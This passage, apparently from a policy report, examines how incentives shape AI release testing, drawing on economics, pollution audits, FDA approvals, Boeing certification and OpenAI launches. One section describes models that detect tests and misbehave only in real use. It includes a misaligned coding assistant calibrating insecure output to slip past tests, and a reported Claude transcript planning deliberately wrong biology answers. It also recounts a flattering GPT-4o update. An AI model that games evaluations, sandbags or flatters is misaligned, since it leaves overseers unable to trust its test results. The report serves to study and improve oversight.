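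*Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) shows that when it becomes easier for a principal to learn about an agent's performance, the principal may find it harder to commit to threats. Suppose a company says it will replace any team that misses a serious fault. If detailed records later show that the team was able but unlucky, the company will want to keep it. The team foresees this and works less hard. *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard* (Crémer, 2009) finds that reducing the flow of information can also strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

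This is a weak reason to do without run logs. The logs would help show whether a team was careless or unlucky, so the company could base its threat on the team's conduct instead of the outcome. Keeping a distance makes more sense when the records show a team's ability but little about its effort.

### Testers who play safe

People who know someone is watching may choose whatever makes them look clever. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) models an expert who wants a reputation for ability. The principal can observe either just the consequences of the expert's choice or both the choice and its consequences.

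Prat's numerical example can describe a tester who has time to check only one of two places for a fault. The fault is equally likely to be in the model's software tools or in its answers to users. Half of all testers are able. An able tester's hunch about where to look is always right if the fault is in the tools, but right only half the time if it is in the answers. Other testers' hunches are right half the time in either case. Nobody, including the tester, knows whether the tester is able.

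A hunch that the fault is in the tools is therefore a sign of ability. An approver who sees where testers look will think better of those who look at the tools, so all testers look there, whatever their hunch. They find the fault half the time, and the approver learns nothing about who is able. If the approver sees only whether the tester found the fault, testers do best to follow their hunches. They then find the fault five times in eight, and finding it raises the approver's estimate of the chance that the tester is able from 50 to 60 per cent.

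The trouble arises only if one choice is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. Prat shows that when the difference is small enough, fear of failure keeps testers following their hunches, and the approver gains from seeing everything. He also finds that the more likely the approver is to observe the consequences, the more safely it can observe the choices too. *Costly transparency* (2012), however, finds that observing both is never the best arrangement when the principal starts with a strong enough belief about the situation. This may apply to an approver that is nearly certain a model is safe.

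Prat's evidence from practice is suggestive at best. He cites a study of American investment funds in which pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds more closely and discussed strategy with their managers. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund also have different clients and goals.

An approver can't adopt Prat's remedy in full, because it needs the test results before deciding on release. But it could wait to see the testers' notes and early guesses. Prat points out that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom of information law, keeps working papers confidential until the government has carried out the decision. An AI company could give the full run log to a reviewer with no say over the testers' careers, and let the testers' managers see the notes later.

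*Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (Tian, 2026) gives another reason to delay disclosure. A firm delegates experiments to a manager with limited testing capacity, and disclosing the results changes the manager's incentive to continue. Under certain conditions, the best plan is to start with no testing, then test at full capacity and disclose everything as the final decision approaches. This plan would poorly suit an AI model that staff already use, because early tests could prevent harm inside the company.

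### Who should report to whom

An approver who receives a report too late has formal authority but little real control. Aghion and Tirole observe that company directors and outside members of thesis juries usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only when the documents arrive. A safety committee that first sees the results the day before a launch is in the same position, and the people who wrote the report, or chose what went into it, have effectively made the decision. The same thing happens when an approver has too many decisions to make.

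Reporting lines also affect what a team tells its superior before either has investigated fully. Sharing an early lead makes it easier for the superior to investigate and overrule the team. A team with a 60 per cent chance of finding its own favourite option does better to keep the lead to itself if it would get 30 per cent of its possible benefit from the superior's favourite, but to share the lead if it would get 80 per cent.

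A team that makes the decision itself doesn't have this worry, because the superior can't overrule it and any extra information helps when the team's own search fails. Aghion and Tirole find that when the two sides want very different things, an independent team communicates more than a subordinate one. This is a reason to give testers control over some decisions, such as whether a release must wait until a certain test is finished. But a team that isn't harmed by delay may test for too long, and Aghion and Tirole advise against delegating decisions when the superior can't trust the subordinate's aims.

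They describe several arrangements in between:

- The subordinate decides, and the superior can reverse the decision only at a high cost. A testing team's order to halt a release might stand unless the board votes publicly to lift it.
- A manager whose aims lie between those of the two sides makes the decision. A head of safety who answers for both accidents and delays might fill this role.
- Several superiors must agree before they can overrule the subordinate. A testing team might answer to both the head of research and a board committee.

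Each of these arrangements protects the team's initiative by making it harder to overrule. The last two could fail if the product side chooses the head of safety or controls both superiors. None of them shows an outside approver, such as a regulator, whether leadership passed on everything it received, so the approver still needs its own access to the records. The terms of that access vary a good deal in practice.

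### A duty to tell without a duty to look

Requiring developers to disclose every risk they know of gives them a reason to avoid learning about risks. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012).

Suppose customers would pay $100 for a system they know is safe, $60 for one they know is risky, and $80 for one nobody has tested, because half of all systems are risky. Testing costs $5 per customer. If the developer must disclose the result, it earns an average of $80 per customer by testing, or $75 after the cost of the test. It earns $80 without testing, so it doesn't test. Customers have no reason to take its silence as a sign of a bad result, because under this rule a developer that discloses nothing hasn't tested.

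Without the duty, silence could mean that the developer is hiding a bad result. If customers therefore pay a silent developer only $60, testing is worth $75 on average and not testing is worth $60, so the developer tests. If customers were less suspicious and kept paying $80, the developer would still test, because it would get $100 after a good result and could hide a bad one, but the public wouldn't hear about the risk.

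Polinsky and Shavell find that compulsory disclosure is better for any given amount of knowledge, but firms acquire more knowledge when disclosure is voluntary, and either effect can be larger. The two rules are equivalent if the firm is strictly liable for all the harm it causes, because customers who will be compensated don't pay less for a riskier product. That result is weaker if liability is capped or if the people harmed can't prove where the harm came from.

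*Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Emeric Henry, 2009) reaches a related conclusion using a model in which a researcher privately chooses how much research to do and which results to show. The decision-maker expects a certain amount of research and treats missing results as bad news, so the researcher does extra work to look honest. Compulsory disclosure removes that motive, so research falls. This is a loss if the researcher would do too little testing without the motive, but it can save money if the extra work was mainly for show.

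A developer that must test as well as disclose cannot choose to stay ignorant. In the example, the developer earns $75 and customers learn whether the system is risky. The two duties together work well when the approver can describe the test exactly. They work less well for an open-ended search, because a developer can comply by searching badly. Li's model of pay suggests that staff who lose money by reporting a finding may keep it from the developer too.

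### When to inspect

An approver who can't watch a team all the time has to decide when to check its work. Suppose the team saves 1 unit of effort each week it neglects its work, but receives a penalty equivalent to 20 units if caught. The approver can inspect one week in ten, and each inspection reveals only that week's work. If the approver announces the dates, the team works properly only in those weeks. If each week instead has a 10 per cent chance of inspection, which requires the same number of inspections on average, neglect carries an expected penalty of 2 units and saves only 1, so the team works properly every week.

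In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (2020), Felipe Varas, Iván Marinovic and Andrzej Skrzypacz model a firm that cares about its reputation and whose hidden effort gradually affects its quality. If the approver inspects only to motivate effort, the best policy is to inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. Under a fixed schedule, the firm would have the least incentive to work just after each inspection, when the next is furthest away.

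Scheduled reviews become more attractive when the approver also needs the information for its own decisions. An inspection soon after the last one reveals little new, so regular spacing avoids wasted visits. When both purposes matter, the best policy may be to wait for a set period after each inspection and then check at random times. A release decision needs a scheduled review anyway, but unannounced checks of the run log could supplement it, since a team that knows the date can put its records in order beforehand.

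### When companies can't see each other stop

A company's leaders may also need to know what a rival is doing before they agree to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with public statements from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic favoured a pause if others paused too. In its model, two firms advance a technology, and a firm that stops can't start again. Continuing raises the risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

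If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology. At that level, the proportional gain in profit from going a little further, with the rival standing still, no longer exceeds the added risk of disaster. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

Slow news can remove that assurance. A firm that stops first falls behind while its rival continues, and the danger remains. If news is slow enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, because neither gains by stopping alone. If news is fast enough, they always stop eventually. Each would still prefer the other to stop first, but as the delay shortens, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion.

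The payoffs determine how slowly news must arrive for an endless race to sustain itself. In one numerical case, with time measured in years, the news must take more than 15 years on average. That case assumes that racing would bring disaster within about a year on average, which gives the firms a very strong reason to stop. The 15-year figure is therefore not a guide to how quickly AI companies need to learn about each other.

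Faster news can do harm when the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh add the possibility that a rival will keep going whatever happens. With the same numbers, if each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is willing to stop, the outcome depends on how long news takes on average. At three years, the firms may stop together or race. At two years, they always race, because each prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a willing rival would soon follow. Improving monitoring only modestly could therefore make a race more likely.

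### A model that recognises the test

Even complete records can mislead the approver if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The model is then another party with private information, and neither the testing team nor the approver can get that information simply by asking for it.

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) treats testing as a game between an evaluator and a model. In one example, a company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that it plans to use 10,000 times. It releases the assistant only if the tests find no insecure code. There is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it acts as if its goal were to write as much insecure code as possible after release.

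| Behaviour of a misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes every test | Chance of misalignment after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code 1% of the time, regardless of the tests | Less than 0.01% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |
| Plans around the tests but can't tell them from real use | 37% | 27% |
| Can always tell tests from real use | 100% | 50% |

In the middle case, the assistant's best strategy is to write insecure code about once in 1,000 tasks, so an assistant that passes the tests produces about ten insecure programs in 10,000 uses. The tests are still useful because they catch most misaligned assistants and make the rest behave well nearly all the time. In the last case, even a perfectly honest team with a complete run log would learn nothing about misalignment.

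Partial recognition can be just as bad. Suppose real use often contains a clue that no test could include, such as a payment that actually reaches a bank. A misaligned model can behave well whenever the clue is missing and misbehave when it appears. Running 100,000 tests instead of 1,000 wouldn't help catch it. If clues are instead common in tests and rare in real use, the model's best strategy may be to misbehave whenever it sees no clue, and more tests can then help.

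None of this requires a model to have conscious intentions. Kovařík and colleagues cite Volkswagen's cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced pollution. They also describe digital organisms that evolved to reproduce slowly during tests and quickly otherwise, although nobody had designed them to. Their evidence from language models is more limited. In one 2025 transcript, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 recognised a test of its readiness for release and planned to give wrong answers to biology questions, but then answered correctly. A single transcript from an artificial setting can't show how often this happens. However, Bengio and colleagues later found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes the problem harder to dismiss.

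Some researchers expect that developers will always be able to make tests realistic enough, or to detect scheming by examining a model's internals. Kovařík and colleagues reply that both expectations depend on guesses about future methods and models, and that a capable model might also learn to defeat such examination. Others worry that tests will eventually become useless for highly capable systems, so improving them creates false confidence. Kovařík and colleagues think the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

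The chance that a model will recognise a test affects how developers should register it. Models train on much of the internet, so a test published in advance may end up in the training data and become easy to recognise. The developer could instead file a sealed copy with the approver before the first run. Records of real use also become more important, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will behave badly after release, and this can be detected if someone is able to notice the harm.

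## Experiments and records from auditing, drug approval and aircraft certification

The best evidence on how testers respond to incentives is an experiment in India that changed who chose and paid the auditors of polluting plants.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sends a report to the state regulator. The plant chose the auditor and paid the bill, although no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while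 a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

With the regulator's help, they ran a two-year experiment on all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed such an audit. A random draw put 233 plants under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
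- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

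Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old rules. About 56 per cent of the engineers' readings met the legal limits, compared with nearly 85 per cent of those the auditors had reported. Many of the false readings fell just inside the limit. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range.

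The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, from 29 per cent of readings to about 5 per cent. The improvement didn't come merely from better firms joining the scheme, because audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported compliance less often at plants under the new rules.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the highest 1 per cent of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11.

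The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator penalised plants. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70 per cent of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when the plant had reason to fear a serious penalty.

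Every plant under the new rules got all the changes, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues think they depend on one another. Without back-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and report as before. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. Pay for accuracy started a year after the other changes, and reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at that point. This is some evidence that accuracy pay had its own effect, but the comparison isn't randomised and something else may have changed at the same time. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund would have no good reason to expect an 80 per cent fall in false reports.

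Back-checks would be harder to use for AI. Two engineers can measure the same chimney ten days apart with the same instruments and expect similar results. But if a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, and two honest evaluators each run 5,000, each has a 39 per cent chance of seeing the danger, and nearly half the time only one of them will see it. Paying evaluators to agree would then penalise honest work. The second evaluator could instead repeat the first one's test on a frozen copy of the same model. That would show whether the first evaluator ran the test and reported it truthfully, but not whether the test was any good at finding the danger.

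Random assignment also needs a pool of competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI models. Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need such time. Cost need not be an obstacle, since they estimate that the Gujarat scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits, though they call these figures far from definitive. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors.

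### Judgments that lean towards the client

The Gujarat auditors reported numbers that anyone with the right equipment could have checked. Much of a tester's work is judgment that can't be checked this way, and it can favour the client even when the tester is trying to be fair. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this problem.

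In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms read five cases in which accounting standards gave no clear answer. Half of them imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others. The experiment can't show which group was right, since an auditor working for an investor may lean towards caution. The participants were also unusually wary. They had all recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent forms mentioned "auditor independence and bias".

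The second experiment put 112 members of the public in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The groups negotiated the sale of a company that a panel of professors had valued at $14 million. After advising their clients, the advisers gave a private estimate that only the experimenter saw, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the panel's figure. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated the effect. Sellers' advisers thought it had raised their estimate by about $0.9 million, and buyers' advisers thought it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million.

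Moore and colleagues paid some advisers a fixed fee and others a share of the client's gains. A third group could hope for future business from the client. The advisers' private estimates did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. With only about 19 advisers on each, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even so, advisers on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients when they had nothing to gain by it.

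The third experiment paid every adviser a fixed fee and varied how well advisers knew their clients. The two sides' estimates again differed widely ($16.5 million against $11.3 million), and getting to know the client made no significant difference to this gap. Advisers who never met their clients were less biased than the rest, though this could be chance. Many advisers were also overconfident, as 57 per cent bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 per cent of the estimates were that close.

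These results differ from those in Gujarat, where new incentives made the same firms far more honest, probably because a pollution reading has a true value that someone else can measure, while the value of a company is partly a matter of opinion. AI evaluators do both kinds of work, counting how often a model gives dangerous instructions and judging whether an odd result is worrying or a safeguard is adequate. Back-checks and pay for accuracy suit the counting. For the judgments, it may help more to have a second person who has never worked with the developer write down a view before seeing the first evaluator's. Moore and colleagues didn't test this remedy, and the advisers in their last two experiments were amateurs in a short exercise.

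### Suspicious results across trial phases

Drug companies run the trials on which approval of their products depends, so they have a reason to make results look better than they are. In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results across Phases* (2020), Jérôme Adda, Christian Decker and Marco Ottaviani looked for signs of this in results from thousands of trials on the US government's public register. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if a drug with no effect would produce one at least as strong less than 5 per cent of the time. If companies were adjusting their analyses to reach that threshold, results should pile up just past it, as the Gujarat readings piled up just inside the pollution limit.

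They found no such pile overall. But in phase III, the large trials that usually come last before approval, they found a jump at the 5 per cent significance threshold among smaller companies. Phase III trials also produced significant results more often than the smaller phase II trials that precede them. One innocent reason is that companies tend to drop drugs that do badly in phase II. This explained almost all of the difference for large companies, but only part of it for small ones.

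A small company's future may depend on one drug, while a large company has more of a reputation to lose. Either could explain the pattern, but the data can't show which does, or whether anyone acted improperly. For AI, the part of the finding with an innocent explanation may be more useful. Developers repair or abandon systems that fail early tests, so a high pass rate in the last round isn't suspicious in itself. To look for suspicious results, researchers would need a public register of many similar tests with a common pass mark. If 100 models had to keep a failure rate below 5 per cent and 40 had reported rates between 4 and 5 per cent, that would be worth investigating.

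### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Approvers also come under pressure to decide quickly. In 1992, Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies for reviews, and in return the agency accepted targets for speed. By 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, it was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, although no law required it to meet these deadlines.

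In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. The odds that a drug would later leave the market for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high in the first group, although the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. According to Harvard News Office (2008), Carpenter thought that the deadlines sped up reviews but also led to many last-minute approvals, which might affect safety.

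The FDA objected at once. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and one of its officials, Douglas Throckmorton, said it approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline. If he was right, the drugs approved at other times were an unusual comparison group. Some may have been so clearly useful that the FDA finished reviewing them early.

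Carpenter later accepted that the study contained errors, but stood by its conclusion and said the FDA's own records contained mistakes. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a corrected 15 per cent chance of later being flagged for severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so the dispute about the records matters a great deal. Reclassifying three drugs would move the figure to 11 or 18 per cent.

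Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the subject in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011). Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the new analysis also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables, meaning other factors that could produce the same pattern. For instance, a drug with ambiguous trial results may take longer to review and also be more likely to cause problems later. It could be approved near the deadline and then withdrawn even if the deadline did no harm. The critics were economists at the FDA, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

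Deadlines fairly clearly bunch decisions together, but it is much less clear that the bunching hurt patients. Abolishing formal deadlines might not end the rush, because drug regulators in many countries also hurry to finish reviews before month-ends, year-ends and holidays. An AI approver could at least record when each review started, when the deadline fell and which questions remained open at approval. Accumulating 88 comparable releases would take a long time, so reading the open questions will probably be more informative than comparing failure rates.

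### The cost of a slow review

The deadlines did speed up access to new drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster access saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs which companies later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000.

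On those figures, the FDA had been taking too long before 1992, and the benefits of faster approval would have outweighed even a real increase in safety problems. However, Philipson and colleagues derived the figures by converting estimated economic gains into years of life, not by counting patients. The fees also paid for more reviewers, so some of the extra speed came from added staff rather than less careful review. Understaffed approvers of AI systems might likewise shorten delays by hiring, without lowering their standards.

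An approval threshold can be too strict for one product and too lax for another. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. Under the usual standard, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. They found that the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

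The same reasoning would support a quicker decision on an AI system that meets an urgent medical need than on a slightly better chatbot. But the harms of delaying a drug don't apply to AI in general. A dying patient may have no substitute for a drug awaiting approval, whereas most people waiting for a new AI model can keep using the old one. A drug's risks also fall mostly on patients who hope to benefit from it, unlike the risks of a model that helps someone attack a hospital's computers.

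### Where the comparison with drug approval breaks down

Several politicians, researchers and companies have proposed licensing advanced AI models the way the FDA licenses drugs. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter, the political scientist who studied the deadlines, and Ezell examine whether that could work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with an official veto that depends at least partly on the results. They argue that it works for drugs because of several conditions that hold much less firmly for AI.

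| What approval needs | Drugs | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A product that the regulator can identify | A registered molecule | A model that changes with further training or when someone connects it to new tools |
| Firms that the regulator can identify | A sponsor files the application and answers for it | The large developers are well known, but smaller groups can modify models and other companies put them to use |
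| Tests for known dangers | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No agreed measures for the worst harms, some of which nobody may have imagined |
| Proof that the tests took place | Registration and outside clinics make trials hard to hide | Developers keep the records and disclose them unevenly |
| Control of unapproved products | Insurers, doctors and the police all help | Developers may train models unannounced or abroad, and thieves may copy them |

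Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these problems the most serious: enforcing the rules, and the lack of large samples and well-defined risks. The second applies mainly to disasters that depend on circumstances outside the test. For ordinary failures, an AI developer can run millions of test conversations and so has far more data than a drug company. A drug trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 per cent chance of showing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one patient in 1,000. As an example of tests that left out the relevant circumstances, Carpenter and Ezell cite the financial stress tests before 2008, which didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices and would have missed the danger however often they were run.

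Some features of the AI industry make an approval requirement easier to enforce. Training an advanced model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it and tell the regulator. High costs may also keep the number of developers small. Drug companies have a strong incentive to behave well towards the FDA, because most of their future profit depends on drugs it has yet to approve. AI developers release new models often, so compulsory approval could give them the same incentive.

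Drug regulation is also weaker in practice than the comparison suggests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, often on condition that the company run further studies. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 such commitments. Anyone who approves an AI system early and relies on later monitoring should expect the same problem, unless the approval lapses when the monitoring doesn't happen. Supervision also needs staff, and while US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, no comparable workforce exists for AI.

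The FDA took decades to acquire its powers. A 1906 law let the federal government remove drugs from the market but not block them beforehand. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof that a drug works in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think that AI rules could develop in a similar way, starting with registration and reporting. The voluntary government review of GPT-5.6 looks like an early step. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the main weakness of a gradual approach is that the worst AI harms might be impossible to recover from. Drug law advanced partly in response to crises, which is a bad way to develop AI rules if society might not recover from the first crisis.

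People often object to strict rules because they fear competition between countries. The history of drug regulation is mildly encouraging on this point. European countries long had looser standards than the United States, but Europe moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider Europe the stricter of the two. However, drugs don't spread across borders by themselves, so one lax country matters less for drugs than it would for an AI model that anyone can copy.

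### Company staff who certify for the regulator

An approver that lacks expertise may rely on the company it supervises to provide it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new aircraft design, but it authorises some of the manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft far better than outsiders do, but they depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and promotions.

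Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a false reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee's investigation report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), cites an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the authorised employees who responded, 39 per cent had perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

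The committee also reported that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, so the company had a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the authorised employees knew about this, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

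Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during flight testing. According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not. In a 2021 report, the inspector general concluded that the arrangement at Boeing did not ensure that the authorised employees were independent enough.

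None of this proves that pressure caused the crashes. Boeing's engineers had also assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and react within seconds, which may have been an honest mistake. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades, during which flying became much safer. Nobody has surveyed a comparable group of engineers whose aircraft didn't crash, so the reports are stronger evidence about how warnings get lost than about how often this happens.

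In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the system of authorised employees but requires the FAA to approve the individuals whom a large manufacturer selects. Supervisors who harass or threaten these employees face fines, and the law also counts giving them duties that conflict with their FAA work as interference. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot's input.

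The law also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024. It found that Boeing's reorganisation of its certification staff had left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide who is laid off first. An AI regulator that relied on a developer's own testers could approve them by name and let them contact it directly, but these safeguards would achieve less if a manager responsible for the launch still set the testers' pay.

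The MCAS case applies most directly to late changes in AI systems. An AI model can also change days before release, after the approver has received the test report. One remedy would be a rule that the approver must be told in writing of every such change and which tests it makes out of date. This wouldn't require anyone to predict rare disasters. Learning from accidents will be harder with AI than it was with MCAS. Investigators could recover flight recorders from both crashes and trace the cause to one piece of software, whereas an AI system may do harm across thousands of separate conversations that nobody connects.

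## Case reports of release decisions at AI companies

Outsiders learn about release decisions at AI companies mostly from former employees, journalists and the companies themselves, because these decisions have rarely had the kind of scrutiny Boeing faced after the 737 MAX crashes, when Congress could demand its internal records. The most detailed accounts concern OpenAI, perhaps because it tests less carefully than others, or because more of its staff have left and talked about what happened there.

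### Launches that staff thought came too soon

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, set up a joint safety board to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, months before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to Kevin Roose of The New York Times in June 2024 and said the board did nothing to stop a wider rollout once it knew. Microsoft first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and that the board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal, one of OpenAI's directors heard about the test from an employee after a long meeting at which the chief executive, Sam Altman, hadn't mentioned it.

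Microsoft's confirmation is good evidence that it skipped the review, because a company has little reason to admit this falsely. We don't know what the board would have found, or whether the test hurt anyone. If Kokotajlo is right that skipping the review had no consequences, the board's approval was a weak safeguard.

The next dispute was over how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The team that checks for catastrophic risks had about a week to test the model, according to a July 2024 Washington Post article by Pranshu Verma and colleagues. The article's anonymous sources said that staff felt pressed to hurry and that the company had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing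 team told the Post that the time had been sufficient but that the company was rethinking its approach.

Deepa Seetharaman reported in The Wall Street Journal that September that a later analysis had found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. But the safety report OpenAI published in August rated persuasion as a medium risk, and the company's rules permitted release at that level. If the rating was right, more testing wouldn't have stopped the launch. Planning the party in advance suggests that leadership had committed to a date rather than to an approval threshold, although leadership may also have expected the model to pass.

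*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that eight people spoke to the Financial Times in April 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched its o3 model. They said staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to run their tests, and they blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

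Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems at the time, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to its automated tests. If these tests now do work that people used to do, comparing six months of testing with a few days exaggerates the change. But automation mainly speeds up the search for dangers that somebody has already thought of. One GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

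The sources also made complaints that an outsider could check more easily than the number of days. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models for dangerous tasks, or train them further to see what a determined criminal could get out of them. The Financial Times reported that it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI had also tested checkpoints, intermediate versions that developers go on to change. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Anyone with access to both versions could check OpenAI's claim by running the same tests on each.

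OpenAI overruled some of its expert testers when it updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had gone well and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this because none of the release tests measured flattery. OpenAI launched the update because users seemed happy with it, and later called this the wrong decision.

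User approval, which helped get the update released, was a particularly poor measure in this case because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the training that had kept flattery in check. OpenAI's account is more believable than most company statements because it admits a mistake, although the company published it only after widespread public mockery. It also gives the approver's own reason for overruling the testers, which leaks seldom do. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such concerns even if nobody could measure them precisely.

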